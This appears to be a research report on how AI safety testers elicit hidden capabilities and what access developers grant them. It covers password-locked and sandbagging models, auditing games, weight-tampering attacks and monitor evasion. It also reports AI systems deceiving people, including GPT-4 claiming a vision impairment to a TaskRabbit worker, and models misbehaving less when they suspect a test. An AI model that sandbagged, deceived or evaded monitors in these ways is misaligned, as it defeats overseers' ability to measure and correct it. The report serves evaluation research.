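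Developers have sold both kinds of training to customers. A customer of a public fine-tuning service uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them, but the developer may inspect the examples first. When OpenAI offered such a service, it checked the training data with its moderation tools and a system based on GPT-4, according to Cointelegraph's *OpenAI gets lukewarm response to customized AI offering*. A tester trying to learn how far training could improve a model's virology skills might have the most relevant examples rejected.

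With unfiltered access, the developer turns that screening off for the tester. Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer can do this without handing over the weights, by keeping the model on its own servers and letting the tester work through an interface. Testing the public service is still useful because it shows what a customer could do with the screening in place, while testing with unfiltered access comes closer to showing what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

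### The elicitation gap

Suppose a model scores *s*₀ when the tester simply asks each question, and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ under *n* other methods, such as better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the best of all these scores minus the score under plain prompting:

elicitation gap = max(*s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) − *s*₀

A model that scores 30% with plain prompts, 38% with tools and 55% after fine-tuning has a gap of 25 percentage points. Trying another method can widen the gap but cannot narrow it. A small gap may therefore mean that plain prompts already bring out everything the model can do, or that the tester didn't try very hard.

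For the same reason, the best score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well in the test, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do the task well. A prompt that supplies the ability itself doesn't count as reasonable, so asking a model to translate like a professional is allowed, but pasting in a French dictionary isn't. One reasonable prompt that works proves that the model possesses the ability, but failed prompts can't prove that it doesn't, because the next one might work.

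Fine-tuning can also push a score too high, and then the lower bound no longer holds. The usual cause is training on tasks too similar to the test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained several models on one example of a well-played game of tic-tac-toe. Most of them then scored close to 100% on the tic-tac-toe test, including models that had not been underperforming on purpose. The computer opponent always responded in the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves it had seen, without getting better at the game in general.

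Luck can also inflate the result. If a tester tries ten training methods that all leave the model's true score at 50%, and measures each on a separate set of 100 questions, the highest of the ten scores will average about 58%. The tester can correct for this by retesting the top-scoring version on questions that weren't used to choose it.

It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning has brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. The difference matters if people could misuse the model only by prompting it, because they wouldn't have access to a skill the model learned during the test. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two by deliberately hiding abilities in models, so that they know in advance which abilities are there.

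### Abilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues trained capable models to give good answers when the prompt contained a secret password and to imitate a weaker model's answers when it didn't. The researchers could then use the password to measure a model's full ability and see how much of it other methods recovered without the password.

The main experiments used models with about seven billion weights, which were small even in 2024. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining a bug in code, and answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

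On the tasks with long answers, supervised fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice test required a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. On the code explanations, training helped a lot, but the model never performed as well as it did with the password.

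Unlocking one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. This would help a tester who has good examples for only part of a dangerous field. Training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did much less to unlock the locked ones.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own hidden ability, and extra demonstrations didn't close the gap. The researchers saw this as a weakness in Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Any developer testing its strongest model has a version of this problem, because it has no stronger model to supply the demonstrations.

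Even without good demonstrations, reinforcement fine-tuning recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and code explanation. It did worse on maths, where the locked model was imitating a one-billion-weight model that almost never solved the problems, so it rarely produced a correct solution by chance.

These locks were probably easier to open than some real ones would be. The researchers had added most of them by fine-tuning a finished model, and such changes may be shallow. When they built the lock into tiny models from the start of training, opening it took two to four times as many examples, though still not many. They also did not try to protect the locks against fine-tuning, which a developer trying to deceive an auditor might do.

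Hofstätter and colleagues used password-locked models again in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to Taylor and colleagues, that paper also found that training on a few examples recovers locked abilities. It found that training a model to stop refusing harmful requests could recover them too, but Taylor and colleagues later failed to reproduce this result in their own setting.

### The UK institute's auditing games

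In both of those studies, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Real testers don't know this, so Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, designed a game to reproduce that uncertainty. A red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged on at least one test. A blue team, which didn't know how the red team had trained the models, had to work out which ones sandbagged and on which tests.

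The red team again used passwords, but disguised the underperforming models more carefully. It trained two copies of a 70-billion-weight Llama model to imitate an 8-billion-weight one. Cedar underperformed on nearly everything unless the prompt began with certain unused symbols. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks, and its password was the number of spaces used to indent the list of tools. The other three models were not trained to underperform, but two of them had distracting habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages mid-answer.

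In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal signals. It then had another 80 person-hours when it could also train the models. To classify a model correctly, the team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to a sandbagger and no more than 50% to an honest model.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate without training | Estimate with training |
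|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on nearly all tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of the small Llama, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team got only Oak right. It had even named Cedar as the one model safe to deploy. Prompting was a poor guide because honest models also improved with some prompts, including ones unrelated to the task. The rules for winning probably encouraged the team to exaggerate, so its estimates shouldn't be read as careful probabilities.

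With fine-tuning, the blue team judged two models correctly, Cedar and Maple. It trained each model it examined on a single correct demonstration from a Claude model, and Cedar's scores rose sharply across the tests. But the team ran out of time before training any model on a hacking task. Training Oak on other subjects didn't affect its hacking, so the team wrongly became less suspicious of Oak. The team had no time to train Yew.

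After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, and its score on that test rose by 35 percentage points. Oak's password raises the score by only 13 points. Fine-tuning had removed the sandbagging, but more than half of the improvement came from something else. A tester who attributed the whole increase to sandbagging would have overestimated its effect by a factor of nearly three.

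Honest models improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. Removal may be enough for a test of dangerous abilities, because the tester needs to know what the model can do more than why it underperformed. Detection still matters to a developer that wants to know whether its models are deceiving it.

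Training the models to comply with harmful requests cut refusals almost to zero, but test scores stayed the same or dropped. Some helpful-only versions may therefore keep underperforming after they stop refusing. Taylor and colleagues suggest that such training could even cause the underperformance, by teaching a model to fail quietly instead of refusing openly.

The games involved ten models, including those in an easier trial round, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same Llama model. The red team had also trained the underperformance directly into the weights, whereas a model that decided to sandbag might have to reason about it in writing, where a tester could catch it. But such a model could also resist training in ways that Cedar and Oak couldn't. It might do well on tasks that looked like training and keep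 underperforming elsewhere, or fail so consistently during reinforcement fine-tuning that there was never a good attempt to reward.

### What prompts miss

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, directly compared prompting with changes to a model's internals. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology with possible harmful uses, while keeping the rest. They saved copies at different stages and added one model from another group, for a total of 65 models to attack.

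The researchers used five attacks that searched for effective prompts and six that altered the model's weights or activations. The original model had answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. The best model from each of the eight unlearning methods scored between 24% and 32%, and guessing would give about 25%. The strongest prompt attack raised those scores to between 27% and 39%. The strongest attack on weights or activations raised seven of the eight to between 57% and 71%. The eighth model resisted better, but unlearning had damaged it so badly that it struggled to write fluently.

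A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that most of these models had lost the knowledge, but a short round of fine-tuning brought back much of it. The models may have relearned some of it, because the strongest attacks used biology papers as training material. The training was so short that the models are unlikely to have learned the subject from scratch, though the experiment doesn't show exactly how much they had kept.

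On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. UK AISI then tried private prompt attacks that most of the researchers hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 of the 65. A fine-tuned model's score may therefore serve as a cautious estimate of what users will manage once they find better prompts, even if only the developer can modify the model. However, all 65 models descended from one small Llama, and it isn't clear that the result holds for a frontier model with more elaborate training.

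Changing a model's internals doesn't always show whether it is sandbagging. After the auditing games, Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Cedar and Oak to try to disrupt whatever made them underperform. The best score across noise levels was on average about 9% higher than the original on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% higher on tasks where it performed well. That difference was too small for a tester to rely on to identify sandbagging.

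### The dispute over OpenAI's testing

By early 2025, only OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models specially trained for dangerous tasks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, praised that commitment in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, but he found little evidence in OpenAI's public reports that the company was keeping it. He argued that companies that skip such tests underestimate what their models could do.

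The Financial Times covered the issue on 11 April 2025 in a wider report on cuts to OpenAI's safety testing. According to the summary in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said testers had recently had only days to do their work. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that, according to the newspaper, OpenAI had done its specialised tests with fine-tuning only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, included a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o on one biology task but no fine-tuning results for o3-mini or the other newer models.

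Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly through automated testing. OpenAI also said that there was no agreed requirement for steps such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and described its methods openly. Adler's complaint was about a promise that OpenAI had made itself, though the company may have been right that there was no industry standard. In the reply that The Decoder reports, OpenAI doesn't name a newer model that had gone through the promised tests.

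On 15 April, four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that Adler welcomed the update as a whole but criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. He wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

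OpenAI did carry out a large fine-tuning study later that year, for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it planned to let anyone download. After the release, users could remove the refusals or train the models for harmful work, and OpenAI could not take the models back. Wallace and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, therefore tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as harmful as they could before releasing it.

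They imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training data and several million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's in-house reinforcement fine-tuning system to make a helpful-only version of the model, which refused almost nothing and lost little general ability, and then to train specialised versions for biology and hacking. They trained the biology version, with a web browser, on public and private questions and on laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted mistakes. They trained the hacking version on the competition puzzles.

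OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, its strongest reasoning model for general release at the time. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level. A model reaches that level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards making a known biological threat.

The biology version improved a great deal on some tests. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, because it refused to answer any of them. The biology version scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%. It did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though it had been trained for that task. Compared with a helpful-only version of o3, it scored one point higher on the test of practical knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests.

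Training the model for hacking improved it very little. Its scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks that required an attack of several steps, every version scored zero without hints. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on a good approach. OpenAI also tried having the model imitate successful solutions and letting it choose the best of several next steps, but scores rose by four points at most. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set at least once.

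Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a browser. These changes had little to add in hacking, because the model had never refused the hacking tasks and a browser was little use on them. The model had also already had extensive general training, which left less for a specialised round to add. A tester with a helpful-only version and good tools might therefore have found much of the elicitation gap in biology without fine-tuning.

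The study may have underestimated what a determined attacker could do, because its training data covered only some of the relevant skills and its tools were basic. It also made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to rival open models, because OpenAI didn't give those models the same training. OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available to the public, and it released the model.

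Outsiders could check parts of this. SecureBio and OpenAI together ran four of SecureBio's biology tests. The trained versions did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. METR reviewed the method for both biology and hacking, starting from an early draft of the paper with preliminary results. METR (2025) states that it did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI kept the trained versions private and described the training only in outline. Other researchers can download the ordinary gpt-oss and train it themselves, but if they get a lower score, they can't tell whether OpenAI overestimated the risk or had better data and equipment.

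The study partly answers Adler's criticism, since it is the kind of test he had asked for. But OpenAI ran it on a model that anyone would be able to fine-tune. It compared that model with o3 without giving o3 the same specialised training, so the study doesn't show how much more capable that training could have made o3.

### When users can't fine-tune the model

The main objection to fine-tuned testing is that it can exaggerate the danger. Most frontier models run only on their developers' servers, and users can't train them, so a user of the public product can't get a skill that fine-tuning produces but no prompt would bring out. Charnock and colleagues accept part of this objection when they describe fine-tuning access as especially valuable for models that users can modify.

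One reply is that a thief who copied the weights could do everything Wallace and colleagues did, given enough money and skill. The strength of this reply depends on how well the developer protects its models and who would want to steal them. A state with its own AI programme could make full use of a stolen model. A small criminal group could probably remove the model's refusals but might not manage much specialised training.

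Public fine-tuning services offer an easier route that doesn't require theft. Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on as few as ten examples jailbroke GPT-3.5. But this route exists only for models that developers open to customer training, and there may be fewer of those in future. Tessl, a software company, reports that OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning platform, starting by blocking new organisations.

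Users may also find better prompts and tools after a model's release that bring out abilities the original test missed. The results from Che and colleagues support using fine-tuning to allow for this in advance, since it usually brought out at least as much as prompts that the researchers hadn't seen. The gpt-oss study suggests that testers may need to allow for only a small improvement in a skill the model has already been trained on heavily. They would have to allow for more if the model lacked basic practice with the relevant tools.

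Sandbagging is the reason for fine-tuning access that depends least on what users can do. If a model underperforms only during testing, its users may get its full ability without training it. GPT-6 Astra lowered its score when instructed to and mostly avoided detection by a monitor, so current models have some of the skill this would take. In the auditing games, prompting did not expose Cedar at all, but fine-tuning on a single example did. This evidence comes from models that researchers had locked on purpose, and nobody yet knows how well fine-tuning would work on a model that underperformed for its own reasons. To a tester who has to allow for sandbagging, an improvement after fine-tuning matters even if no customer will ever train the model. But the tester can't assume that all of the improvement was hidden ability, as Oak's 35-point gain shows.

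## What independent testers received from each developer, 2023 to 2026

### GPT-4 and the Alignment Research Center

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit whose testing team later became METR. ARC wanted to find out whether GPT-4 could keep itself running without human help. It asked whether a program on a cloud server, with a small amount of money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to shut down.

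ARC built such a program by connecting GPT-4 to a loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand subtasks to copies of itself. ARC then tested the model on tasks the program would need to do, such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its traces on the current one. In the best-known example, the model asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

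ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) qualifies that finding by noting that ARC couldn't fine-tune the model and never had the final version. The final version could work with longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems, two areas where weaknesses had limited the earlier versions.

ARC could therefore conclude only that a few early versions, run through one simple program and without extra training, couldn't survive on their own. It couldn't tell whether the released model would do better, or how much fine-tuning would add. OpenAI agreed, writing that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make "a reliable judgement" about these abilities in the released model. OpenAI described both as next steps but did not delay the launch for them. In this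 passage, it doesn't explain why ARC had neither the final version nor fine-tuning access.

OpenAI had some evidence that training after pretraining changes a model's abilities very little. On a set of multiple-choice exams, the GPT-4 base model averaged 73.7% and the version trained on human feedback averaged 74.0%. But scores on individual exams rose or fell by up to 13 points, and exam questions don't test whether a model can sustain work on a long project, so the similar averages did not remove the need to test the final version.

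ARC's testing team later tested the released model. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave 12 tasks to each of four agents, which are language models connected to tools. Two agents used the GPT-4 that customers had from 14 March 2023, one used a pre-release version of GPT-4, and one used Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The team chose tasks it considered easier than surviving in the real world, so an agent that failed most of them was probably far from being able to survive there. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. A student had agreed to be the target of the phishing task, but one agent researched a different person with the same name.

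The models often refused tasks. When an agent wrote that it couldn't complete one, a human overseer replaced that sentence with one in which it agreed to make a plan, then let the model continue. This usually stopped it from refusing again. The overseer made ten of these edits in the phishing run, covering about 6% of the agent's actions. The replacements never gave the model information about the task.

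Kinniment and colleagues made these edits partly to get a rough idea of what a model without trained refusals could do. This is a limited replacement for a helpful-only version because someone has to watch every run, the tester must be able to rewrite the model's side of the conversation, and the method works only when the model refuses openly.

The team had now tested the released version but hadn't trained any of the models further. Kinniment and colleagues warned that fine-tuning could produce much more capable agents, even if the training was unrelated to replication, and that their results set no upper limit on the risk from a given model.

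### OpenAI's models after GPT-4

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the group's fifteen model reports since 2023. METR marks twelve of them as partnerships with the developer, all covering models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. A partnership can involve any version of a model, so which version METR received has to be established from accounts of the individual tests.

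In February 2025, METR was still working with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, which it received a week before release, according to Longterm Wiki's *METR’s GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations*.

By the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI was giving outside testers early checkpoints and final release candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In November 2025, the institute compared eight developers' disclosures about external testing, using public documents and the companies' survey answers.

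OpenAI named nine external testers of GPT-5, including METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). When the survey asked for the highest level of access any of them had received, OpenAI listed the ordinary interface with the usual filters, the same interface with the filters off, and a "helpful-only" or base model with no filters. The longest period of continuous access was between two and three weeks. The entry doesn't match versions to testers, so it shows that at least one tester received a version without refusals, but not which tester.

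METR's next report on an OpenAI model shows a different way of dealing with missing access. In November 2025 it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming tasks. It read the model's reasoning and also relied on written assurances from OpenAI, as it had for GPT-5. Among other things, OpenAI stated that:

- it hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant abilities;
- its training hadn't directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
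- it had shared any methods or internal tools known to improve the model's performance drastically;
- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results.

METR didn't verify these statements but assumed they were true for its assessment. With a helpful-only version and fine-tuning access, it could have investigated the first and third itself. In its own checks, METR found no sign of sandbagging in the model's reasoning, and the results fitted the trend from earlier models. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to mislead it significantly without leaving evidence, but described its evidence for this as weak.

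METR received much more for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 than ARC had for GPT-4. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint before release, a railfree version (one without refusals) and the model's raw chain of thought. It also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex coding tool and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. ARC had not received the final version of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune the model. METR also doesn't list fine-tuning among the items it received.

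METR also described a problem that testing either version could not solve. OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get around restrictions. If a later model showed less of this behaviour, it might be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid being caught. METR considers it impossible to tell which through ordinary testing before release, because a tester would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

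OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 summarises METR's work but does not mention that METR had the railfree version. This is a good reason to treat the omission of a version from a report as missing information rather than as a sign that the developer withheld it.

The GPT-5.6 card is clearer about SecureBio, which received two pre-release checkpoints and a railfree version with the biological filters off. SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of a private tester getting the versions it needs to test both capabilities and safeguards.

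Irregular's access is harder to establish because OpenAI reports the tasks and scores but doesn't state which safeguards were active. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of hacking tasks. In one of them, FrontierCyber, a model must find and exploit unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, but none of the nine hardest, and found a flaw in a widely used database system that let read-only users change or delete data.

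Some of the testers probably weren't subject to OpenAI's filters, which restrict large-scale searches for software flaws by users outside its programme for vetted security workers. A tester who met those filters would have had trouble finding serious flaws at all. This is an inference, though, and the 178 unsolved challenges are difficult to interpret without knowing which version was tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also doesn't specify which version Irregular used.

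The GPT-5.6 card also doesn't specify which safeguards were active during Apollo Research's tests. Apollo looks for deception, so its bigger difficulty is that a model may behave well because it suspects a test. In 16% of samples, Sol wrote that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. OpenAI acknowledged that Sol may have suspected a test less often, or may have suspected one just as often but written it down less often.

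Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a joint experiment with OpenAI on the o3 model. When researchers removed passages from the model's reasoning in which it considered whether it was in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Suspecting a test therefore made o3 misbehave less often. Testers can run this experiment only if the developer lets them edit the model's reasoning, which standard black-box access doesn't allow, even with a helpful-only version.

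OpenAI gave another group of testers a version with the safeguards on, because their job was to break those safeguards. Four private red-teaming firms had access to GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June 2026. They attacked an interface that behaved like the product but also showed them the filters' verdicts and the reasoning of the model that checks for threats, neither of which real attackers would see. OpenAI says it fixed everything these firms found before launch.

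### Anthropic's models

METR has worked with Anthropic since Claude v1.3 in 2023, and its partnership reports include reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7. Less detail has been published about which safeguards were active for these models than for OpenAI's recent models.

The Future of Life Institute's entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, lists a pre-release snapshot for Apollo Research and an early one for UK AISI. Both groups looked for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or attempts at self-preservation. Anthropic gives external testers access through its API, with settings that prevent it from storing their prompts or the model's answers. The entry doesn't specify whether either snapshot had its filters off or its refusals removed.

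In early 2026 METR examined Anthropic's arguments about risk as well as its models. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of its users or developer. METR (2026) had further non-public materials when it reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Reviewers can use such documents to find a weak argument or a missing test, but not to learn how a model would answer a question that it normally refuses.

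METR ran its own tests on Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September 2026. It had API access over 10 business days and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on a limited budget. METR (2026) wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own danger thresholds.

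METR's summary of this access does not specify what safeguards, if any, were in place. The omission matters less here than it would for a biology test, because safeguards are unlikely to make a model refuse to speed up a training program.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 describes a helpful-only variant with reduced safety training and weaker refusals, which the company used in its own tests of whether the model could run a covert influence campaign. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the external testers but doesn't specify which version either received.

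Apollo Research has proposed that if a developer's own tests relied on a certain kind of access, outside testers should get something equivalent, unless the developer can show that the testers don't need it or that an alternative works as well. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic could reasonably argue that METR's research tasks didn't require a helpful-only version. That argument would be much weaker for an outside group that wanted to repeat the influence test.

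The same rule would apply to tools for changing what goes on inside a model. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to suspicion of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. In Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken suspicion in 6.5% of cases, but the model voiced suspicion in only 0.8%. An outside tester who can read only the model's text would miss most of these cases. Apollo wants developers that use such tools to offer testers an interface with the same function, which they could do without handing over the weights.

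In October 2026, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It based its conclusions mostly on non-public evidence about the company, so they reveal little about which version of a model a tester can obtain. METR has also continued to use public models for its own capability tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used public models to measure skills that matter for AI research, and found these skills increasingly difficult to measure.

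### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that the highest level of access it had given external testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro was black-box access to a preview version with the filters off. This implies that no outside tester had a helpful-only version, which would have been a higher level of access. Much like SecureBio with GPT-5.5, Google's testers therefore had a model with the filters off but the trained refusals still in place.

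Google's terms were more generous in other ways. Testers had three to five weeks, longer than OpenAI's testers had with GPT-5, and could send more queries than ordinary or business customers. Google did not log or keep their prompts or the model's answers unless a tester agreed to share them. The testers covered autonomous systems, cybersecurity, risks to society, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

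Google doesn't name these testers, but it describes them as civil society and commercial organisations and pays them for their time. They chose their own methods. Google's staff then reviewed the answers, rated how harmful they were and wrote the reports. Because the testers are unnamed, outsiders can't ask them what they received or whether they agreed with the ratings.

METR has also tested Google's and xAI's models, but its list of partnership reports includes neither company. Its summer 2025 progress report mentions evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 4, along with Claude 4 and several Chinese models (METR, 2025). Elsewhere, METR names xAI among the companies that have given it access and free usage, but does not describe the versions it received.

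xAI's survey answer goes further than Google's. The company reported giving external testers a helpful-only or base model, without filters, for more than five weeks. It added that all the external safety tests were complete before broad use inside the company, and that it released the same version that had gone through the final round. If this is accurate, xAI's testers had fewer safeguards and more time than Google's. But xAI didn't name a single tester, so nobody outside the company can confirm it.

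The survey also counts a helpful-only version and a base model as the same answer. OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai all gave this answer, and their entries don't show which of the two they provided. A tester with only a base model could easily underestimate what the finished assistant would do without refusals.

The survey has no entry for Meta on external testing of Llama 4. Meta published that model's weights, so outsiders could remove its refusals after release, but this doesn't help a tester who wants to warn the company before release. Apollo Research cites the system card for a newer Meta model, Muse Spark, as evidence that the model had speculated about being in a test. Apollo also reports having worked with all frontier AI developers on tests before release, but doesn't specify there which versions the developers provided.

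### Chinese developers

Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, is the only one of the three Chinese companies in the survey with an entry for external testing. It worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, on what it called "general safety issues". It reported sharing a helpful-only or base model without filters and with no limit on queries. Outside testers checked for hacking, scheming and awareness of being tested before the model was in broad use inside the company.

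As written, these terms are among the loosest in the survey. They reveal less about dangerous abilities than they might, because "general safety issues" could cover anything from offensive language to weapons, and the entry doesn't link the helpful-only or base version to a particular test.

DeepSeek and Alibaba have no entry. METR has tested their models without company involvement. It published reports on DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and a third on several DeepSeek and Qwen models that June, and it marks all three as done without the companies. Anyone can run such tests once a model's weights are published, but by then it is too late to influence the decision to release it.

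### What testers may publish

Much of what is known about access comes from developers, and testers often need permission to publish more. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone.

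OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, though it considers the arrangement a good step towards such oversight. Unlike Google's testers, METR accepts no payment for such work. This removes one possible source of pressure, but the developer can still control what the tester publishes.

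For Claude Opus 5.5, METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

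Other developers' publication terms vary. According to the survey, OpenAI let testers publish without approval after a model's release if they had tested the released version. Testers needed its permission to publish work done before release, and it had the final say over what went into its system cards. xAI allowed publication after a review and possible redaction. Z.ai required no approval after release.

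OpenAI's rule restricts what testers can say about the versions most relevant to this report. They can speak freely about the public product, but if they find something dangerous in a helpful-only checkpoint before release, they have to ask OpenAI before telling anyone else.

### Access by developer and model

The table lists the clearest published cases. "No" means the source rules out that kind of access, either directly or by describing a version that excludes it. "Not stated" means the source's description of the access leaves this unclear. Survey entries give the date of the survey.

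| Developer | Model | Date | Tester | Filters off | Helpful-only | Fine-tuning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, early versions | March 2023 | ARC | Not stated | Not stated | No | *GPT-4 Technical Report* |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Nov. 2025 | Nine named groups, not matched to versions | Yes, for some | Yes, or a base model, for some | Not stated | Future of Life Institute |
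| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov. 2025 | METR | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | METR |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | Yes, biology | Not stated | Not stated | SecureBio |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | METR |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | SecureBio | Yes, biology | Yes | Not stated | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | Irregular, Apollo Research | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI |
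| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | From June 2026 | Four private red-teaming firms | No | No | Not stated | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Sept. 2026 | SecureBio | Yes | Yes | Not stated | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Sept. 2026 | Irregular | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Claude v1.3 | 2023 | METR | Not stated | No | Not stated | Kinniment and colleagues |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nov. 2025 | Apollo Research | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Future of Life Institute |
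| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Sept. 2026 | METR | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | METR |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nov. 2025 | Unnamed | Yes | No | Not stated | Future of Life Institute |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Nov. 2025 | Unnamed | Yes | Yes, or a base model | Not stated | Future of Life Institute |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | Nov. 2025 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Yes | Yes, or a base model | Not stated | Future of Life Institute |
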